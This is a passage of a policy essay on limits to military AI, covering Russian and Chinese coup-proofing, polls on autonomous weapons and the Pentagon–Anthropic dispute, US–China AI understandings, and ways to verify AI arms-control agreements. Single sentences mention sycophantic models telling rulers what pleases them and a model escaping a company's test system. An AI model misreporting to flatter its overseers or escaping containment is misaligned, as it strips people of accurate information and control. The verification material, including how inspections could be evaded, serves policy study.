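Russia makes less effort than China to appear restrained. It argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 it was one of only three countries to vote against a UN resolution calling for more talks on them. Neither Russia's courts nor its parliament has stopped Vladimir Putin from using a weapon.

The limits on Russia's battlefield AI are mostly practical. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, which searches for and selects targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese and contained an American Nvidia chip. Ukraine has reason to publicize such finds, but the account is consistent with both sides' need for drones that can operate when jamming cuts the link to a pilot. Russia has also lost many of the people who could build its own systems. Its digital minister said in late 2022 that about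 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country.

Putin's fear of his own armed men is well founded. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries seized a military headquarters in Rostov, shot down several aircraft and drove most of the way to Moscow before turning back. Few soldiers tried to stop them. Putin had created a national guard in 2016 that answers directly to him, and he had let Wagner grow into a second army. Dividing armed forces this way makes it harder for any one commander to take over, but it also gave Prigozhin the troops he used to rebel.

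Secrecy and fear have done more visible damage. In February 2022 many Russian officers learned only a day or so beforehand that they would be invading Ukraine, and the plan assumed that Kyiv would fall quickly. In July 2023 Major General Ivan Popov said in a leaked recording that his superiors had dismissed him for complaining about casualties and a lack of artillery support. A court later jailed him for fraud. Better AI would not have saved the invasion plan if the officers supplying its data had been as frightened as those who wrote the plan.

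An autocracy's political controls can interfere with its own military operations. When Russia's communications regulator slowed the Telegram messaging app in February 2026, pro-war bloggers complained that soldiers at the front relied on it to coordinate.

Yet Russia has kept fighting for years and has learned fast in some areas, including drones. A war that threatens the regime gives a ruler strong reasons to promote people who win, as Saddam did after 1986. Coup-proofing is therefore likely to weaken an autocracy most at the start of a war, before defeats force the ruler to choose between guarding against a coup and winning the war.

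### How AI could loosen these constraints

Leaders' fear of their own officers and false reporting are the internal constraints that most clearly reduce an autocracy's military power. China's diplomatic positions don't rule out anything its army is known to want. Its content rules shape models' answers to the public, and the army can undo most of their effect. None of these constraints makes a democracy's own limits less restrictive. A review in Washington would take just as long if Xi had dismissed half his generals. But a weaker rival makes the delay less dangerous, so the purges count against the objection's fourth premise, that the gap affects security. They barely weaken the third, because China has accepted no equivalent limit.

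Democracies shouldn't assume these weaknesses will last. If AI could read every officer's messages and reliably spot a plot, a ruler would have less need for other forms of coup-proofing. He could allow large exercises, promote able commanders and let them act on their own judgment. Surveillance, which Beraja and colleagues studied on the streets, would then strengthen the army as well as the regime. But a system that flagged innocent officers would frighten the rest into the same caution that a purge does.

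AI could also help rulers get around officials who lie. Satellites and sensors can count working tanks without relying on a colonel who may exaggerate. But the people who build and run the system control whether the count reaches the ruler, and they have the same reasons as the colonel to please him. The *PLA Daily* has expressed worry about sycophantic models, which suggests that the army is aware of this problem.

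A ruler who replaced his officers with AI that follows orders would no longer need to find generals who are both loyal and competent, or worry that one might refuse to fire on a crowd. But he would depend on the people who write and update the software and control access to it. He would have fewer people to fear, but each would have more power than a general had, and he couldn't purge them without losing the ability to run his army.

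## What publics, allies and engineers do in response

The legitimacy argument is a reply to the objection's fifth premise, that no benefit of a limit makes up for the lost capability. Voters may be more willing to fund an army they trust, and young people to enlist in it. Allies may share more intelligence with it, and engineers may be more willing to build its software. A limit could then leave a democracy stronger against China even though it removes a capability.

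The argument requires people to care about the limit, act differently because of it, and add to military strength by doing so. Surveys test only whether they care. Evidence on the other two conditions comes from what people have done, and it is thinner and less favourable.

### Attitudes to military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan, Germany and Finland. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The most extreme use, a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention", scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89). Respondents were more accepting of AI that identifies targets for air strikes, and still more accepting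 of AI that analyses satellite images.

The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that measure was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. A moral conviction that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with overall support (−0.01), but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. The survey measured attitudes at only one point in time, so it can't establish causes. It does suggest that a limit on autonomous killing would address a real public concern, and that limits on military AI in general would be much less welcome.

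Public support for military AI rises when people think about a rival. Brookings (2018) asked 2,000 American internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then asked them to answer again, assuming that adversaries were already developing such technologies. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a similar 2025 Gallup survey about AI-enabled autonomous weapons.

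| Survey | In general | If other countries are doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | 30% for, 39% against | 45% for, 25% against |
| Gallup, 2025 | 39% for, 48% against | 53% for, 32% against |

The two shifts are seven years apart but almost the same size. Roughly one American in seven seems to favour restraint only as long as rivals show it too. Axios named China in its 2025 headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, but Gallup's published account of the question mentions only "other nations".

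Brookings asked the same people both questions in sequence, which may have encouraged them to answer the second differently. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) avoids this problem with an experiment, part of a survey of 2,500 Americans, that randomly varied what people read. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among those who read that rivals were already developing them, and also among those who read that allies were. Fear can't fully explain this, since few Americans expect their allies to attack. Some people may conclude that a weapon is acceptable if everyone is building it. Reading about foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people can support both the weapons and a treaty against them.

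Researchers have long disputed how well experiments like this measure settled opinion. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, found in a 2016 study that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that all his scenarios favoured the weapons, and that none showed them malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz denied any bias. He also pointed out that someone who opposes autonomous weapons may just oppose weapons in general.

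In a newer study, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target. This information affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. In *Too Brutal for War*, an American experiment on several types of weapon, Herzog (2026) found that expected civilian deaths mattered most to people, but that the type of weapon also mattered. A government could therefore win some consent with a limit that visibly prevents mistakes, and perhaps a little more by giving up a weapon people find repellent.

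Opinion on AI surveillance depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 54 percent of American adults called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy, while 30 percent called it necessary for safety. A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 45 percent in favour of the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44 percent against.

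An autocracy's surveillance can also lose support when people learn how it can be used. In an experiment published in 2022, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao tested 750 college students' support for China's social credit systems, which collect records on people's and companies' behaviour. Support fell among students in China who read that the government could use the systems for repression, and it did not rise among those who read that the systems help to keep order. The Chinese government responds by keeping such information out of the news, which is much harder for a democracy to do.

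### Polls on the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave pollsters a real case to ask about. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters surveyed from 8 to 12 March, after the ban.

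| Poll | The choice it offered | Company | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or require them to give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| Change Research | Side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth | 47% | 31% |
| Change Research | Let the company decide how the military uses its software, or let the military use any important American technology (23% chose a compromise) | 42% | 17% |

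Other polls are less informative. *New Poll* (Rocco 2026) reported that 75 percent of Americans want "meaningful human judgment" in decisions to use lethal force. But the poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had publicly criticized the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and few people would oppose judgment described as "meaningful". By contrast, a survey by the market research company EMI-RS (2026) found support evenly divided.

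The company came out ahead in these polls, but mostly among people who dislike the president. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 percent to 4, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. When a company imposes a limit on a government, trust can fall among one party's supporters about as much as it rises among the other's. A rule about the weapon itself has much broader support. In Morning Consult's survey, 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. If a government wants consent, this is an argument for putting limits in statutes, where they don't look like one company's politics.

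Few people felt strongly enough about any of this for it to decide their vote. About 56 percent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Customers did react, making Claude the most popular free app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No 1 on app stores*. But downloading a free app takes little effort and does not help an army.

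### Recruits, and what changes in a war

Young people, whom armies need to recruit, are the most opposed to military AI. In Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults, Americans opposed using AI to select military targets by 51 percent to 36 percent. Among those born between 1997 and 2008, 69 percent were opposed and 24 percent were in favor. Soldiers may also have doubts. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found stronger opposition among military personnel than among the general public, and the strongest among active-duty troops.

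US Army recruitment totals show no sign that opinions about AI are keeping young Americans from enlisting. The Army missed its 2022 goal by about 15,000 recruits, but it met its 2025 goal of 61,000 four months early, while the Pentagon was rapidly expanding its use of AI. Higher pay and new preparatory courses probably explain more of the recovery than anything to do with AI, and an effect on a few hundred specialists wouldn't show up in totals this large.

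People also accept things in wartime that they reject in peace. In 1917 the United States went to war with Germany largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to do the same to Japanese ships, and few Americans objected. In September 2001, just after the 11 September attacks, 55 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, only 40 percent thought so.

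A limit on battlefield AI that helps the military win support in peacetime may help much less in wartime, when the army most needs recruits and money. Frightened voters may also agree to drop a limit on domestic use, and the surveillance it prevented can continue after the fear has passed.

### What allies share, and on what terms

The United States has dozens of allies that would fight beside it and China has few, so the United States has more to lose from anything that weakens alliances. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) explains why AI makes coalitions harder to run, even when the allies are on good terms. Smaller allies may lack the money and data that AI requires, so they struggle to do their share, and their systems may not work with those of a richer partner. AI also speeds up combat, which leaves governments less time to consult each other. An enemy can also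 use AI to create mistrust between allies, for instance by faking a recording of an allied leader.

Limits could make these problems better or worse. In the Kosovo war of 1999, French leaders vetoed some of the targets that American commanders wanted to bomb. They could hardly have reviewed the more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A rule that slowed strikes might therefore keep an uneasy ally in the coalition. But allies with different rules have trouble operating together. NATO commanders in Afghanistan complained for years about dozens of national "caveats" that restricted where some countries' troops could go and what they could do.

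The best evidence that accepting a limit can win useful cooperation from allies comes from a dispute over bank records. After 2001 the US Treasury searched records of international bank transfers for signs of terrorist financing. The records belonged to SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In February 2010 the European Parliament voted 378 to 196 against an agreement that would have let the searches continue, mainly because of worries about privacy, and the Americans lost access to the records SWIFT kept in Europe. Negotiators then added safeguards, including a requirement that Europol, the EU's police agency, check every American request. Parliament approved the new version in July by 484 votes to 109, and the United States regained access to the data.

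The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on commercial data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. In October 2022 President Biden issued an order restricting what American intelligence agencies could collect, and the EU approved a third arrangement the next year. These transfers matter far more to companies than to armies, but the rulings show that allies' objections can have the force of law, in which case even a friendly government can't ignore them when it needs American help.

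Allies have also reacted to how the United States uses force. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because British officials believed American strikes on them were illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report. The strikes continued, so the Americans evidently didn't depend on British help. Access to territory can matter more. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the army lost its northern front. But the vote was about the war as a whole, and no rule about weapons would have changed it.

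Plenty of evidence suggests that allies put security first. In 2015 Germany's foreign intelligence service cut back the internet data it gave the NSA, after a scandal over whom the Americans were spying on. According to press reports, it was cooperating fully again by early 2016, soon after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. Ukraine has used facial recognition software from the American company Clearview AI since March 2022, including to identify dead Russian soldiers. In the same year, the French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview 20 million euros for how it had collected people's photographs. A country fighting for its survival is unlikely to turn down a partner because the partner's AI has too few limits.

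### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic's newest models gave allies a more immediate worry. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. By the company's account, the government gave no reason but seemed to think it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

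The order treated Britain and France like China and Russia. Before the order, 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in software. President Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera article. The European Commission asked Washington not to discriminate against its partners. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology.

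The government partly lifted the order within two weeks. Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) that it kept control over which companies could use the models, and that OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model. The Commerce Department fully withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the models were available again the next day.

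The order restricted foreigners and did not limit the American government, so this episode doesn't test how allies respond to limits on government use of AI. Macron and the Commission complained about access and equal treatment, not about American surveillance or autonomous weapons. Much like the Pentagon with Anthropic, the allies had come to rely on a supplier that could cut them off. Trump's memorandum a week before the order was meant to protect American forces from the same risk.

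A limit that addressed this worry would restrict Washington's power to cut off its allies, for example by requiring it to give notice and a reason. It would hardly weaken the American military, though it could delay an urgent response to a dangerous flaw.

It is less clear whether allies will now act differently. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, described countries' renewed interest in having their own AI. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) adds that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. That would be a change in conduct, but European governments were trying to reduce their dependence on American technology well before June, and none of them has a model as good as those it briefly lost.

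### Engineers

Engineers could in theory hurt an army more than voters or allies could, because only a few thousand people know how to build the best models. Their opinions look much like the public's. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for a 2020 CSET report, and most were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so neither covers the people who have joined the leading companies since.

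Managers seem even less reluctant to work with the Pentagon. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but considered its contract rules one of the biggest obstacles. This suggests that simpler contract rules would bring in more companies than a new ethical limit would.

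Staff protest has worked once, in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It has achieved much less since. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal, objecting that the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy. OpenAI went ahead with the deal, and Google made its own the following month.

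The companies' military work has grown, whatever their staff think of it. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In June 2025 the Army swore in executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels. The next month Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon agreement as large as Anthropic's. Even Anthropic, which had the strictest terms, was deeply involved. American forces reportedly used its model Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

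Limits may still affect where engineers work. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped, but so may its rapid growth and the popularity of Claude among programmers. The figure also predates the dispute with the Pentagon. If limits draw talent from one American company to another, the country as a whole gains nothing against China. It would gain only if limits attracted people who would otherwise have stayed abroad or avoided the field, and those people are hard to count because they don't show up in open letters or resignations.

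## Agreements between rivals and how they could be checked

If China kept the same limits on military AI as the United States, neither country would fall behind the other by keeping them, and the strategic objection would lose most of its force. The two governments have reached three understandings about AI since 2024, but they have announced no way to check whether either side is keeping to them.

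### What Washington and Beijing have promised

When President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence, so neither can easily deny it. The promise is also easy to keep, since no ruler wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. But it covers only the decision, not the software that warns a president of incoming missiles or recommends targets. A president with ten minutes to act on a false warning has little control. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.

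During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", SI meaning "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council used almost the same words, with "AI" instead of "SI".

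A warning channel could stop a malfunction from turning into a war if both sides know what to report and somebody answers, though it wouldn't limit how either side uses AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants the US and China to be able to alert each other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of their own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

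The published wording does not define an incident either. A model that breaks out of a company's test system and a naval drone that rams a frigate would require very different people to talk to each other. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York before the summit, so the channel may suit the escaped model better than the drone. For military accidents, a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces may matter more. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details of the memorandum.

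Hotlines with China have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend that the two governments start talking regularly before a crisis occurs.

The understanding of November 2026 comes closest to a battlefield limit. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in three ways:

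- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are very different limits. On a strict reading, the version about "any military decisions" would rule out the guns that warships use to shoot down missiles automatically. The version about launching operations would let a general approve an invasion and leave every later choice of target to software. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and he mentioned no checks or penalties.

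China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it reports no agreement about military decisions. Trump mentioned only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Beijing may well have accepted Bessent's version in private, but it can still deny doing so.

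Both armies could probably keep the promise without changing anything. American commanders already decide on major operations, and so does Xi, who seems reluctant to delegate, given how many generals he has dismissed. If the promise takes nothing away from either army, it can't be a handicap, but it is also little evidence of whether China would accept a limit it disliked.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding. China has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. It might object to some AI limits for the same reason, since capping advanced chips at today's numbers would preserve an American lead.

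Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argued in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Declarations and the UN talks

Wider agreements have attracted many countries, but seldom all of those with the strongest armies. In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI. Under it, countries should review new systems for legality, test them, train their users, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed the declaration, which isn't legally binding, but China and Russia have not. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from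 the final version.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the great powers one by one:

| Summit | Outcome | Notable absences from the list of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States, backed a more detailed "blueprint" | China |
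| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles | The United States and China |

At the meeting in Spain, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but not ones that hold them back against their adversaries. The Netherlands still signed the principles, which are loose enough that signing probably restricted it very little.

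The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons aim for a firmer agreement. A group of government experts in Geneva has worked for years under a treaty on inhumane weapons, and its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block it. Many delegations want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Even complete success would have produced only a basis for further negotiation, and no treaty on autonomous weapons yet binds any army.

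Russia and the United States are both obstacles to a treaty. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had not opposed the previous year's resolution. More than 150 countries voted in favour. A government that votes this way can't fairly blame only its rivals for the lack of a shared limit.

### Why arms control is so rare

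Two rivals who both arm often end up poorer and no safer, yet countries have seldom agreed to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a country will sign an agreement only if it can catch the other side cheating. But checks strong enough to do that may also expose secrets that an enemy can use in a war.

Suppose a country can allow its rival inspections ranging from 0 (none) to 10 (complete access). The rival needs at least level 6 to notice cheating in time, but above level 4 it would learn where to aim its missiles. No level is acceptable to both sides, so both keep arming, although both would prefer a deal. If a new sensor could catch cheating at level 3, both sides could accept a deal at level 3 or 4. On this theory, countries can get more arms control by finding checks that reveal less, even if their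 relations don't improve.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein got rid of most of his chemical and biological weapons but obstructed the inspectors who came to confirm it, because he feared that full access would show his enemies much about how he protected himself. The fear was reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Coe and Vaynman also studied the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that the three arms races together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

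Satellites helped to make the nuclear agreements of 1972 possible. They could count missile silos from space, without anyone opening a gate.

AI makes the conflict between checking an agreement and protecting military secrets nearly as severe as it can be. For example, a drone might find a target by itself and then wait for its operator to press a button before it attacks. Removing that step from the software would turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one without changing the hardware, so an inspector couldn't tell by looking at the drone whether it waits. The inspector would have to examine the software, which would also show how the drone recognizes a tank and therefore how to disguise one. Even then, the owner could install another version the next morning.

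In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that make a technology hard to control: its military and civilian forms look alike, and it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. A tank, by contrast, has no civilian version that a government could plausibly claim to be building.

### Checking who trains large models

Most research on verification concerns limits on which models anyone may train. These are easier to check than limits on use because training a leading model takes a huge amount of equipment in one place. Barnett describes a scheme in which countries ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and keep running existing models.

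Checking such an agreement begins with counting chips. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end chips and rely on a few suppliers of memory and specialized machinery, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. A government could smuggle chips, stockpile them before the rules took effect, or keep them in military data centres that it refuses to open. As China expands its own chip production, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

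Software can help to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Delaying the signal only makes the chip look farther away than it is. To cheat, someone would have to steal the chip's secret key and answer from an approved location, or keep the chip disconnected, which would look suspicious. Nvidia was reported in December 2025 to have built a version of this software that its customers could choose to install.

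Knowing where a country's chips are doesn't reveal how it uses them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed six largely independent ways to find out. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers thought that the six methods together could eventually give each country confidence that the other was complying, but warned that nobody had yet built some of the technology or seriously tested it against attacks.

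A device on the network cables could look for signs of training in the traffic patterns without reading the data. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data almost continuously, while chips that answer users' questions work in much smaller groups. This difference is becoming less reliable because a growing part of training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and learn from its successes, and these attempts look much like ordinary use from outside. A country could also tamper with the device or split the training among many small sites. Barnett suggests looking for suspicious data flows between sites, but accepts that a competent adversary might disguise them.

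If nobody trusts the devices, Barnett's last resort is to switch off or disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would be convincing, but both countries would lose everything else the chips were doing.

Sealed logs let an inspector check the past without seeing everything at the time. A computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. Here is how a log based on hashes could work for training:

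1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives the inspector only their hashes, which reveal nothing about the model.
2. The inspector later picks a few intervals at random and asks for the saved copies and the training data used between them.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. If the results don't match, or the copies don't match their hashes, the developer has to explain why.

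Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tested methods of this kind on fairly small language models in 2023 and caught a wide variety of attempts to fake the record. Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a data centre's chips are doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 26 percent if the share is 0.1 percent. These checks don't cover chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

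A related method can check which model a data centre is running. Language models choose their words partly at random, but if the operator fixes the random numbers in advance, a second computer with the same model should produce nearly the same text. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in *DiFR* (2025) that a few hundred words of output could reveal whether an operator had secretly substituted a compressed version of a model. The method requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which the owner of a military model would want to keep secret. A neutral, sealed computer might solve this if both armies trusted the people who built it.

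Human inspectors can find things that devices miss. They can compare a data centre's electricity bill with the work it declares, count the machines, and question staff. A 1987 treaty set a precedent for lasting access. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same outside one in Utah. They could check what left the factories without learning everything that happened inside. However, inspectors can't find sites they aren't shown, and Barnett doubts that countries will open their military data centres or secret research programmes.

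Whistleblowers are more promising for detecting secret training than for detecting most other kinds of cheating. Few people can advance the best models, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Regular interviews could give these researchers a safe moment to speak. But a Chinese engineer who reported on the army would risk a long prison sentence, while an American one could turn to courts and newspapers. A system that relied on whistleblowers would therefore probably expose American cheating sooner than Chinese cheating. It would also expose less cheating as AI does more of the research, because fewer people would know about it.

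Intelligence agencies can look for large AI data centres without the other country's permission. A site with 100,000 leading chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. But a country could hide such a site inside an existing industrial complex, or build many smaller ones to avoid detection. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a determined state can hide its work from foreign intelligence, although that kind of programme needs far less electricity than a large data centre.

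All these checks get weaker as training gets more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slow rate about 11,000 would be enough in two years, and about 1,200 in four. At the fast rate, 28 would be enough in two years, too few for any satellite to find. Barnett therefore wants to restrict some AI research as well, which would be harder to check than chips and much less popular.

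### Checking how an army uses AI

Even a perfect check on training wouldn't show whether China's drones wait for human approval, because the army may already have the model it needs. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The biggest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so no country can prove that it has deleted every copy. A drone needs much less than these models do. The chip that Ukrainian intelligence reported finding in a Russian drone was a type that companies sell for robots.

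The same methods therefore perform very differently on the two kinds of limit:

| Check | Ban on large training runs | Human approval of drone strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Useful while training needs many thousands | Almost useless, because one small chip is enough |
| Devices on chips | Promising, though partly unbuilt | Weak, because a drone may be offline and its owner can reprogram it |
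| Sealed logs | Tested on small models | Could show after an attack whether someone approved it |
| Inspectors | Useful at declared sites | Would learn how the weapon finds its targets |
| Whistleblowers | Few people know, but they are easy to identify | Many soldiers know, but military discipline keeps them quiet |
| Intelligence | Large sites are visible from space | Captured weapons are good evidence, but mostly after a war has started |

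Sealed logs are the most interesting option for weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that an army should record each attack by a remotely controlled weapon, including what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. The army would keep the record secret but hand over its hash. If someone later accused it of letting a drone choose its own targets, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack alone. They would see one past engagement and not the whole system, the kind of limited disclosure that Coe and Vaynman recommend.

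An army could still cheat by leaving attacks out of the log, or by having an operator approve every attack without reviewing it. Reports about Lavender in Gaza suggest that careless approval is a danger even when there is no treaty to evade. A log would also have to work for drones that lose their radio link, which are the ones armies most want to make autonomous.

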